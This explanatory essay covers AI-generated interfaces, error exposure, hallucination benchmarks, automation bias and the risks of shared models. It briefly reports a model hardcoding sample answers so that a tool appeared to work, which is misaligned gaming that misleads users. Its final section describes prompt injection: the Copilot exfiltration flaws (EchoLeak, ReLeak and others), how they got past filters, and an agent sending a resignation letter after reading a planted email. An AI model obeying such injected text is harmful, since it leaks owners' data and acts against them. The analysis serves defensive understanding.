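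A page that runs without errors can also be useless the next day. In *TASKARTISAN*, Chen and Pavel (2026) asked six professionals to create a tool for their own work with Claude. A business analyst made one that turned business formulas into database queries. It looked great, but when he entered his own formula, he found that the model had written the sample answers into the code. If the model did that with the owner's invoices, the list would be correct only until somebody paid.

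When a model builds a screen from tested components, its buttons can call only functions that a developer wrote, and a person can read the whole plan in a minute, but users get only what the library contains. The Microsoft system generally chose suitable components. Its mistakes often involved replacing a specialised chart with a generic one or leaving out small explanatory text. Its good scores came from automatic checks and a language model's ratings, so they are weak evidence that people would find the screens usable. Still, components seem the better default for a program that holds customer records, while free-form code suits a page that explains fractals, where a broken slider does little harm.

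### Google's preference study

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether people like generated pages. They drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and dropped 8 that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also chose 100 requests for information, ranging from a family trip to the Grand Canyon to "is 897 prime?" Raters compared the generated page with four alternatives: plain text, the formatted text chatbots normally produce, the top Google search result, and a page a freelance web developer had made for the same prompt. The raters saw two results at a time and chose one or called a tie. Two raters judged each result.

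| Generated page compared with | LMArena: generated page preferred | LMArena: alternative preferred | Information: generated page preferred | Information: alternative preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Developer's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |

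The researchers conclude that the generated pages are at least comparable to the developers' pages in half of cases. That figure combines wins and ties on the LMArena prompts. For the information requests, wins and ties total 44.5%.

The developers' pages also set a modest standard. Eighteen freelancers made them for $100 to $130 each, spending about three to five hours on a page. They could use AI tools, but the researchers declined to answer their questions. A screen that a company has tested on its customers for years would be harder to match.

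Waiting time didn't affect the ratings, because raters saw pages generated in advance. Generating a page often takes a minute or two, and showing it while the model is still writing roughly halves the wait. Someone planning two weeks in Japan would hardly mind, but few people would wait a minute for an interactive version of "no, it's 3 × 299", the answer to the question about 897.

People probably do prefer generated interfaces to chat. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and Georgia Tech, also report that people preferred them to conversation, with an improvement of up to 72%. In their system, the model writes a structured description of the interface, then the code, and refines the result over several rounds. But Google's raters only said which result they preferred. Google's study didn't measure whether they could finish a job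 faster or with fewer mistakes, or what they would think of a page that looked different on every visit.

### Predictability, efficiency and explorability

People may want one control for getting a known result and another for trying things out. Liu, Sra and Xiao (2026) built this idea into AlignUI, a method that treats three preferences separately: predictability (getting results without surprises), efficiency (spending little time and effort) and explorability (trying many possibilities).

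Ten people were first asked to adjust the lightness of an image with several controls. Seven chose preset buttons as the most predictable, and nine chose a slider as the best for exploring. GPT-4o recommended a text field for efficiency, but only two of the ten people agreed.

The researchers then collected 720 preferences from 50 people on eight image-editing tasks. AlignUI gives this data to the model, which finds similar tasks, looks up what people preferred for the quality the user cares about, and picks from a fixed list of controls. In the final test, new participants (the paper reports both 72 and 78) compared the model's choices on six new tasks, including aligning text and placing a logo. For all three qualities, they preferred the choices that drew on the collected data. Using 30 responses per quality and task worked better than using 10 or 25.

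The participants also saw the model's reasons and scores for each choice, so they may partly have preferred the better explanation. The test covered the choice of controls but not their layout. The distinction is still useful. The owner might want buttons for "7 days" and "14 days" when setting a payment deadline, but a slider to see how the bank balance would change if customers paid sooner. AlignUI's test of predictability is incomplete, though, because no participants came back a week later, when the controls might have changed.

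### Keeping what the user has set up

Maru, a research system by Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), carries the user's way of organising information from one generated screen to the next. It stores four kinds of rules, which for the owner might group customers by region, list invoices under each customer, put the largest debts first and define "late" as more than ten days overdue. Users can set rules by typing, dragging things on the screen or editing a list. Dragging updates the current screen immediately, without calling the model.

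Twelve people tried both Maru and a version without the rules, whose model still received a log of everything the user had done. They planned a picnic with one system and researched careers or graduate programmes with the other, accepting or rejecting each generated screen. Between the first and second halves of the session, the acceptance rate fell from 74% to 61% with Maru and from 71% to 33% without the rules. One participant asked the version without rules to add activities to a calendar it had just made, but it made a new calendar instead.

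Participants also needed fewer attempts to get a screen they were happy with, averaging 5.6 with Maru and 7.8 without it. But they rated their sense of control only slightly higher, at 3.25 out of 5 with Maru and 3.00 without.

The rules also caused problems. About 97% of the rules users created came from ordinary requests and dragging, which is convenient but lets people build up rules without noticing. Maru added many more by itself. The average number of active rules rose from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last. The two participants with the most rules accepted only 33% and 50% of their screens. One of them had moved from comparing living costs to choosing a research lab, and rejected three screens in a row that still had groupings for housing. Kim and colleagues suggest letting rules expire or tying them to one part of a task.

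The sample was small, with twelve people whose average age was 24, but the drop without rules is large enough to take seriously. However, Maru doesn't keep everything in the same place. The owner's regions might be tabs on one screen and columns on the next.

### Do changing screens make people slower?

The main objection to generated screens is that people get fast at software partly by learning where things are, and a new layout makes that knowledge useless. According to *Improving Command Selection with CommandMaps*, beginners have to look through a menu's commands, so the time they need grows in proportion to the number of commands. Experts mostly decide from memory, and their time grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 commands to 40 makes a beginner's search four times as long, but an expert's time grows by only a small, fixed amount with each of the two doublings.

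People's spatial memory for interfaces can be remarkably good. Gutwin (2021) cites an experiment in which people could recall the positions of about 30 commands on a blank Microsoft Office toolbar. Scarr (2014) found that enlarging, shifting or tilting a whole display hardly disturbs people's memory of it, but moving items relative to each other does.

Experiments with self-changing menus mostly support the objection, but the effects are modest. In *Dynamic versus static menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) had 63 people use both a fixed menu and one that kept moving the most popular items to the top. People who started with the changing menu were slower than those who started with the fixed one, but in the second set of tasks the kind of menu made no difference. 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

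In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere timed 27 students on 200 menu selections. The students took about 307 seconds with a fixed menu and 8% longer, about 332 seconds, with one that rearranged itself. When they could rearrange the menu themselves, the 22 who did so properly were as fast as with the fixed menu, and 15 of the 27 liked this version best.

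The fixed menu had an unusual advantage, because the researchers knew in advance which items the students would need and put those at the top. In the practice round, the students took 411 seconds with an ordinary menu that nobody had arranged for them and 354 seconds with the self-changing menu. The researchers didn't test that difference for significance, but it suggests that a changing menu can be faster than a badly arranged fixed one. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) found that people worked faster when the program's guesses were more accurate, and that accuracy and predictability both made them more satisfied.

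All these menus changed much less than a generated screen can. Users can still apply most of what they know when a menu swaps one item, but very little when a table becomes a map. The penalty for a fully generated screen is therefore probably higher than 8% for work that people do every day.

### Tasks too rare to learn

Supporters of generated screens can reply that people use most features too rarely for this kind of learning. The menu experiment provides some good evidence for this, because its selections came from 20 weeks of an office assistant's work in Microsoft Word. Four items accounted for 567 of her 788 choices from three menus. She chose 29 of the 47 items at most twice, and many of them never. Keeping those 29 in the same place for 20 weeks did very little to speed her up.

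Rare needs also differ from person to person. Chen and Pavel found that the tools their six professionals made had little in common, and existing analysis software supported none of them. For such a job, there may be no suitable screen unless the model generates one. Chat is no more stable than a generated screen, since, as *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) points out, each new message moves everything above it.

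Conklin, Capra and North (2026) go further in *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* and argue that users will quickly learn what each generated control does "because they asked for it". They don't test this claim, and it seems too optimistic. The owner asked for help chasing customers, not for a button marked "Send", and can't tell from the request whether the button emails one customer or all of them. Some rare jobs, such as closing the year's accounts, are also important, and for those an unfamiliar button is a bigger worry than a slow one.

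The reply therefore holds for rare tasks but not for frequent ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner would need four minutes to find the right menus for a yearly job and the model needs one minute to make a screen. The generated screen saves three minutes. If the job becomes daily, the owner soon learns to find the menus in ten seconds, and generating a new screen each morning wastes 50 seconds.

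One compromise is to save a generated screen once someone uses it again. Chen and Pavel compared this approach with ordinary Claude in a test with 12 professionals. Building reusable pieces took longer at first but made repeated tasks faster, so the total time was about the same. With more repetitions, the approach would presumably have saved time overall. A program can also keep undo, save and send in fixed positions and let the model design only the area between them.

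### Accessibility and testing when every screen differs

A team can test a single screen with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud to blind users, and fix whatever fails, but nobody can do that for every screen a model generates. Even 30 tested components in five positions allow 30⁵ arrangements, or about 24 million.

Models don't yet handle accessibility reliably by themselves. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (Sawicki, Leś and colleagues, 2026), experts found that model-designed screens had well-structured layouts but did not reliably meet accessibility standards or provide working interactive features. *LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (2026) adds that most systems that generate screens have no way to verify that the screens comply.

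Conklin and colleagues propose checking every control before the user sees it. Code can measure the contrast between text and background, confirm that the keyboard reaches every button and reject an image without a description, but it can't easily tell whether the description is right. Tested components also help, because a developer can try each one with disabled users. The remaining faults come from combining components. For example, two buttons may both be labeled "Send". A sighted user can tell them apart by position, but a blind user hears the same word twice.

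Some faults need human reviewers. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) proposes automatic scores for readability and factual consistency, followed by reviews from accessibility specialists and users. A log links each comment to the requirement it concerns, so developers can correct the rule behind a bad screen. Reviewers could presumably see only a small share of the screens, so it is important to choose the right ones. Research practice lags behind this proposal. According to *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), most studies of generated interfaces still report whether the code works or ask a handful of people to rate a few examples.

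Developers also need a record of what each user saw. If the owner reports that a button emailed the wrong customers, a support worker can't look up that button in a manual. When the screen is built from components, the program can redraw it exactly from the short plan, as long as it has also kept the data and the old versions of the components. The program has to store the whole page if the model wrote it in free code.

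Generated screens could still benefit disabled people. Years before language models, the SUPPLE project generated interfaces to suit a person's devices, tasks and preferences (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008). A model could give someone with a tremor larger buttons in every program, or give someone who reads with difficulty plainer labels and fewer steps at a time. But these users need stability at least as much as others do. If a button moves, someone who has learned the order in which a screen reader announces the screen can't glance around to find it, and may have to listen to the whole screen again.

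## How errors reach users and how many go unnoticed

When a button moves, the user at least sees that something has changed. A wrong figure in a summary looks just like a right one, and the owner may act on it for months. Error exposure, the number of errors that a person doesn't catch, can be written as a formula:

`unnoticed errors = N × e × (1 − c)`

N is the number of outputs the person sees, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that the person catches.

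A more accurate model can still increase the number of unnoticed errors. In another invented example, the owner sees 100 outputs a day from embedded models, counting every summary, label and suggested reply. If 2% are wrong and the owner catches 60% of those, 0.8 errors a day go unnoticed. With a model that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the owner turns on more features, sees 400 outputs a day and catches 40% of the errors, so 1.2 go unnoticed. There are two errors a day in both cases, so the increase comes from the owner catching a smaller share of them.

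In this example the extra outputs exactly cancel the gain in accuracy, so the rise in unnoticed errors comes entirely from weaker checking. An owner who still caught 60% of errors would miss 0.8, as before. Even with weaker checking, the share of outputs that are wrong and unnoticed falls from 0.8% to 0.3%. The formula treats all errors alike, so a clumsy phrase counts as much as a wrong bank account number.

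Nobody seems to have measured all three quantities for the same group of users. The evidence is best for e, but even those published numbers are easy to misread.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, publishes one of the most quoted measures. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

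`incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)`

This fraction excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to half of all questions. It declined to answer the rest or got them partly right.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the models' other scores, these rates show roughly what happens on 100 questions:

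| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.) Opus 5.5 gets about 7 more questions right than Carbon and about 12 more wrong. It might well suit someone who checks every answer, but a user who checks very little is safer with Carbon, because a user can't overlook a refusal to answer.

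In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in the rate from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, the rate had risen to 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. A model that goes from 60 right answers in 100 to 67 while its rate rises from 50% to 59% gives about 20 wrong answers both times.

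*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its own figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, while Artificial Analysis had the same model at 51%. With a gap that wide, the two figures presumably measure different things, and neither means much without its definition.

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, on questions hard enough to separate the best models, whereas a model that summarises an email has the email in its context. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, is closer to office work. It covers 100 professional PDFs with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers. In September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all of a task's criteria on 33.2% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

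Meeting every criterion is a strict standard. With about 13 criteria for each document, a model that met each one 92% of the time would get everything right only about a third of the time. Which of these rates should worry the owner depends on the job. A missing footnote hardly matters in a summary for general interest, but one missing from an insurance policy may contain the exclusion that decides a claim.

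Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements, because they leave nothing suspicious on the screen. When GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, its score on one test of questions about software fell by 14 points, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new model leaving out key facts more often.

### Summaries of news and mail

The best-known failure of an embedded feature involved the notification summaries that Apple introduced on its phones in late 2024, which condensed groups of notifications into a line or two. That December, a summary appeared under the BBC's name with the false claim that a murder suspect in New York had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. It complained, more false headlines followed, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple later brought them back as an option with a warning.

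The public caught these errors quickly because thousands of people get the same news alert, and a broadcaster has good reason to object to a false one under its name. Errors in summaries of private mail are harder to catch. If a summary gives Costa's payment date as the 13th instead of the 30th, the recipient is probably the only person who will ever read it, and is reading it to avoid opening the message.

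Many more people now see AI summaries of their email. In November 2026, Google extended two Gmail features, summaries of long threads and a tool that drafts replies, to adult users of Workspace, its paid office suite. Previously, only personal accounts and some Workspace editions had them, according to Sood (2026) in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, quotes Google's note that both features are on by default, and points out that a small firm's long threads are often about invoices, appointments and payroll. People who never decided to use a model therefore now see more of its output. There seems to be no public error rate for the summaries.

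### Google's AI Overviews

Search is the embedded feature with the best public data. Google often puts an AI Overview, a short answer written by a model, above its ordinary results. The AI start-up Oumi checked these answers for the New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google says the study has "serious holes".

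News reports turned the remaining 9% into alarming totals, which depend heavily on how many searches produce an AI Overview. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. If every search produced an Overview, 9% would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour, which fits the "tens of millions" reported in the Times. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which would require roughly half of searches to produce one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found Overviews on 13.7% of them. At that rate, the total would be about 7 million an hour.

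So the same accuracy figure supports totals that differ by a factor of seven. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) rightly warns that such numbers are difficult to determine. The 9% is also uncertain, since SimpleQA's questions aren't a sample of what people type into Google. The share of searches with Overviews in the audit also varies widely by type of search. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, so someone who mostly asks Google questions sees far more Overviews than someone who mostly types website names.

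Results also depend on what counts as one output. The auditors split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. Oumi counted whole Overviews and found unsupported facts in about half. These results are closer than they look, because if each Overview makes six claims and each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support, about half of all Overviews will contain at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may still be true and have come from another source.

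In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google prints a notice under its AI answers that they may include mistakes, which in practice leaves users to find the mistakes themselves.

### Why people miss errors

Checking Overviews against the pages they link to has become less useful as the answers have improved. The Decoder reports that the linked pages failed to confirm 37% of the older model's correct answers and 56% of the newer model's.

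Suppose a user opens every link and suspects any answer that the linked pages don't support. Assume for simplicity that the pages never support a wrong answer. With the older model, 100 answers would include 15 wrong ones and about 31 false alarms, which are correct answers that the user suspects. That is about two false alarms per error. With the newer model, 100 answers would include 9 wrong ones and about 51 false alarms, or nearly six per error. People who get that many false alarms tend to stop checking.

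Many users don't start checking the answers they get. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, sends fewer people on to other websites. Some of the users who didn't click surely had a good answer and no need to, but users can't compare an answer with a page they haven't opened.

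Even people who know enough to spot a machine's errors often accept them because they don't check its output enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

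All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output, so a warning label probably wouldn't do much better. But the trial was small, the doctors were working through written cases under time pressure, and mistakes could not harm real patients.

Half the cases in that trial were traps, whereas errors in a good product are rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a task like screening luggage. Volunteers missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that c falls as a model improves.

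Wolfe's experiment also shows a limit to this idea. The share of images with a missed object fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, because the objects became much rarer, which more than offset people missing a larger share of them. Poorer checking alone is therefore unlikely to cancel out a large gain in accuracy. Unnoticed errors usually increase only if people also see many more outputs, as the owner did.

Explanations can make matters worse. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles and cites research in which the presence of an explanation made an AI system seem more capable, whatever the explanation said. An explanation can also convey more certainty than the model's calculations justify, or emphasize some reasons over others. The paper lists "seamless" design as a further risk, because an interface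 without friction encourages people to act on impulse. Inline suggestions that the user accepts with one key involve very little friction.

An explanation is more useful when it gives the user something to check. A user can confirm "Costa, 30 January, from the message of 2 December" in seconds if it links to the sentence in that message. "Based on your recent correspondence" sounds reassuring but gives the user nothing specific to check. Even quick checks reduce any time saved.

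### Losing the skill to check

Automation bias leads people to miss errors they could have caught. Using a model for a long time may also leave some people unable to catch errors, either because they lose skills they had or because they started as beginners and never acquired them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

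The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), which is the skill someone needs to check a model's work. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. The study came from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result. It covered only one session, so it doesn't show whether the developers would have caught up after a month.

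The most cited evidence for the loss of an existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the system. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of patients in the three months after.

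That drop is large for experienced specialists in such a short time, and may be suspiciously large. The study didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. The system also recognised images rather than writing text. Still, the result fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument that long use of agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them.

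How much this matters for office software depends on the task. If the owner forgets how to word a polite reminder, the loss is small, since anyone can judge whether a reminder is polite. Forgetting how to reconcile a bank statement is worse, because a wrong reconciliation looks fine to someone who can't do one. Skills also fade slowly, so a six-month trial of an office assistant would probably miss the loss.

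### When programs share a model

The formula so far treats each error as a separate event. That's reasonable for one model in one program, but many programs rent their models from the same few suppliers.

Suppose Costa writes that it will pay on "03/04/2027", meaning 3 April. The owner's mail program, calendar and spreadsheet come from different companies but all use the same model, which reads the date as 4 March. The mail summary gives 4 March, the calendar shows a reminder on that day and the cash forecast counts the money in March. The agreement between the three programs would remove any doubt the owner had, even though it comes from a single misreading.

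Asking the same model again has a similar weakness. For *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people use a model to answer factual questions. All five generated several replies and compared them. One said they would tend to trust the model if the first three replies agreed, and that they could not compare more than three. The researchers then built a tool that splits a reply into single claims and shows how many other replies support or contradict each one. Ten people tried it and found it useful for judging which claims to rely on.

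Any method that compares repeated runs, including this one, detects errors only when the wrong answers vary. In the researchers' example, a model that knew nothing about a man called Rodrigo described him as a footballer in Manchester, then a footballer in Madrid, then a Costa Rican actor. But if a model always reads 03/04 as March 4 when the user means 3 April, the method would miss the error because the answer is the same each time.

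A model from another company is a better check, but by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed. Toloka also reported that rival models fail the same tasks in the same way.

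Suppose one model is wrong on 2% of invoices and a second model, with the same error rate, rereads them all. If their errors were independent, the second would also be wrong on only 2% of the invoices the first got wrong, so at most 0.04% of all invoices would get past both with an error. Now suppose that half of the invoices the first got wrong are also hard for the second, which gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those and catches all the other errors. Then 0.6% get past both, at least 15 times as many, so a supplier that multiplies the two error rates will promise customers far fewer errors than they will get. The second reading still removes 70% of the errors, which may well justify its cost.

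Ordinary code fails in different ways from a model, so it can be the more valuable check even when it is much cruder. For example, a rule that compares each payment date with the invoice's terms would flag 4 March if the terms were 60 days from the start of February.

Sharing a model can also make errors hit many users at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use software that misfiles something important on 1% of days. If their models are unrelated, about ten firms have an error each day, and their accountants can handle it. If they all depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, all 1,000 firms need help on the same day, about once every 100 days. The average number of errors is the same, but the accountants can't keep up.

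### Outages

Users notice an outage because the summaries stop, so it adds little to the number of unnoticed errors. But it stops all the language model features at once.

Sharing one model across programs makes interruptions less frequent but leaves the owner with no working alternative during one. Suppose the owner has three programs, each using a model that is unavailable 1% of the time. If the three models are unrelated, at least one program is without its model about 3% of the time, but all three almost never are at once. If the programs share one model, all three are without it 1% of the time.

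Using models from different companies doesn't make their failures fully independent, because the companies rely on some of the same services. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Most of the disruption lasted about three hours. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file used to detect automated traffic, which had unexpectedly doubled in size and crashed the software that read it.

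A three-hour outage of the summaries is only a nuisance if the owner can still read the mail and sort the invoices by hand. The more of this work the owner has forgotten or never learnt to do, the more harm an outage does. Small models that run on the laptop would keep working, but they too would give everyone the same errors if everyone used the same model.

### People and older software also make mistakes

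Defenders of embedded models can fairly point out that serious errors also go unnoticed in software without them. "Growth in a Time of Debt", an influential 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, used a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries, and nobody pointed out the mistake for three years. Automation bias did far more harm across Britain, where courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system whose faults produced false shortfalls.

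The reply is right that an error rate means little by itself. The Decoder notes that the study of AI Overviews didn't test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results. Many web pages are also wrong, so 91% may be an improvement, but that study can't show whether it is.

A fair comparison would give people with the model and people without it the same tasks and the same amount of time. It would count the errors that remain after everyone has checked their work, and weight them by the harm they do. The model's raw output would look too error-prone next to a person's finished work and too accurate next to a person's first draft. The test would also have to run long enough for habits to form, since people check a new tool more carefully than one they have used for a year.

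It should also separate old work from new work. Suppose that before the model arrived, the owner handled 100 items a day by hand, got 3% wrong and later caught half of those errors, leaving 1.5 unnoticed. The improved model leaves 1.2 unnoticed errors a day across 400 outputs. About 0.3 of these fall on the 100 items the owner used to handle, a fifth as many as the owner left. The other 300 outputs add 0.9 unnoticed errors a day, and those outputs are worth having only if the owner gets something useful from them.

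## When text the model reads contains instructions

The errors so far were accidents, but someone can also cause them on purpose by writing text for the model to read. Suppose the owner's assistant can read and send mail. A stranger sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains, further down, an instruction to forward last month's bank statement. If the assistant follows it while preparing a summary, the owner may never find out. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction from its user.

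### Instructions and data in one prompt

An ordinary mail program also handles text from strangers, but it mostly stores and displays that text. Even a filter that moves every message containing "invoice" can only do what its owner set it up to do.

Older software has confused data with instructions too. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that this problem has a proper fix. Developers can keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent, because the program's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email form one prompt, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it.

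Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark outside text so that the model is less likely to act on it. David C agrees that such methods help, but they reduce the chance of a successful attack without eliminating it. A low rate of successful attacks is more worrying than an equally low rate of accidental errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If a malicious email works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

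### More programs, more ways in

A chatbot that reads only what its user types gives strangers few ways to attack it. Embedded models read emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, much of it written by other people. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that every component of an agent widens the "attack surface", meaning the places where an attacker can try to get in.

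How much the danger grows depends on how the programs are connected. Suppose the owner has five programs, and each reads one kind of outside text and can do one risky thing, such as sending mail or paying a bill. If each program has its own model, there are five pairs of source and action. If one assistant works across all five, any source could trigger any action, so there are 25 pairs, including a calendar invitation that triggers a payment. In this respect, a model inside each program is safer than one assistant for everything. But the separation isn't complete, because the calendar's model might copy an instruction into a note that the mail program's model later reads.

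Developers also tend to grant more access than the task requires. The agencies' examples include a calendar bot that needs only the meetings of the person asking but can see everyone's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the model can access private data, it reads text an attacker might control, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For instance, a model that reads strangers' emails and can send replies can't leak private data if it has no access to any.

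Even without a model, a mail client combines private data, text from strangers and the ability to send messages. A designer who embeds a model there has to withhold at least one of the three from the model to avoid that combination.

The ways data can leave a system can be hard to recognise. For example, displaying an image from the web means contacting the server that stores it, and that request can carry information. The rule also covers only data theft, and an agent that deletes files or cancels meetings on a stranger's instructions does damage without sending out any private data.

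### Leaks from Copilot

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker only had to send an email. Copilot could retrieve it during normal use and then leak private data without the recipient clicking anything. Copilot had access to data including emails, Teams chats and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

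According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and a feature that removed links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft web address that the security rules allowed. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

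ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes a later flaw, SearchLeak, which could expose emails, files and one-time login codes if the victim clicked a link. The link led to a Microsoft address, so security filters might not catch it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, a leak that also involved tampering with the assistant's memory. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its servers too.

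On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought the company behind the EchoLeak research. Faisal (2026) summarises the findings in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. As with EchoLeak, the recipient did not have to open the attacker's email, but did have to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot could then leak confidential data through an image, a file it created or code it ran. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks.

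Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed them on September 17, November 11 and November 15. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same dates for the fixes. The slowest fix took at least 87 days. Cato sells security products for AI, so it benefits when customers worry, but Microsoft itself rated the code flaw critical.

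Faisal points out that Copilot's abilities to show images, write files and run code each became a new way for data to leak. This is a problem for suppliers because they advertise those abilities. Copilot isn't necessarily more vulnerable than its rivals, since Willison (2025) had seen similar attacks on a dozen products by the time EchoLeak became public.

Cato knows of no real attacks that used the ReLeak flaws, which is somewhat reassuring. But according to the Australian guidance, a hijacked agent acts under a trusted identity, so its logs can look legitimate and delay detection.

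### A resignation letter nobody meant to send

Browsers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. A language model that OpenAI had trained to look for attacks planted a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

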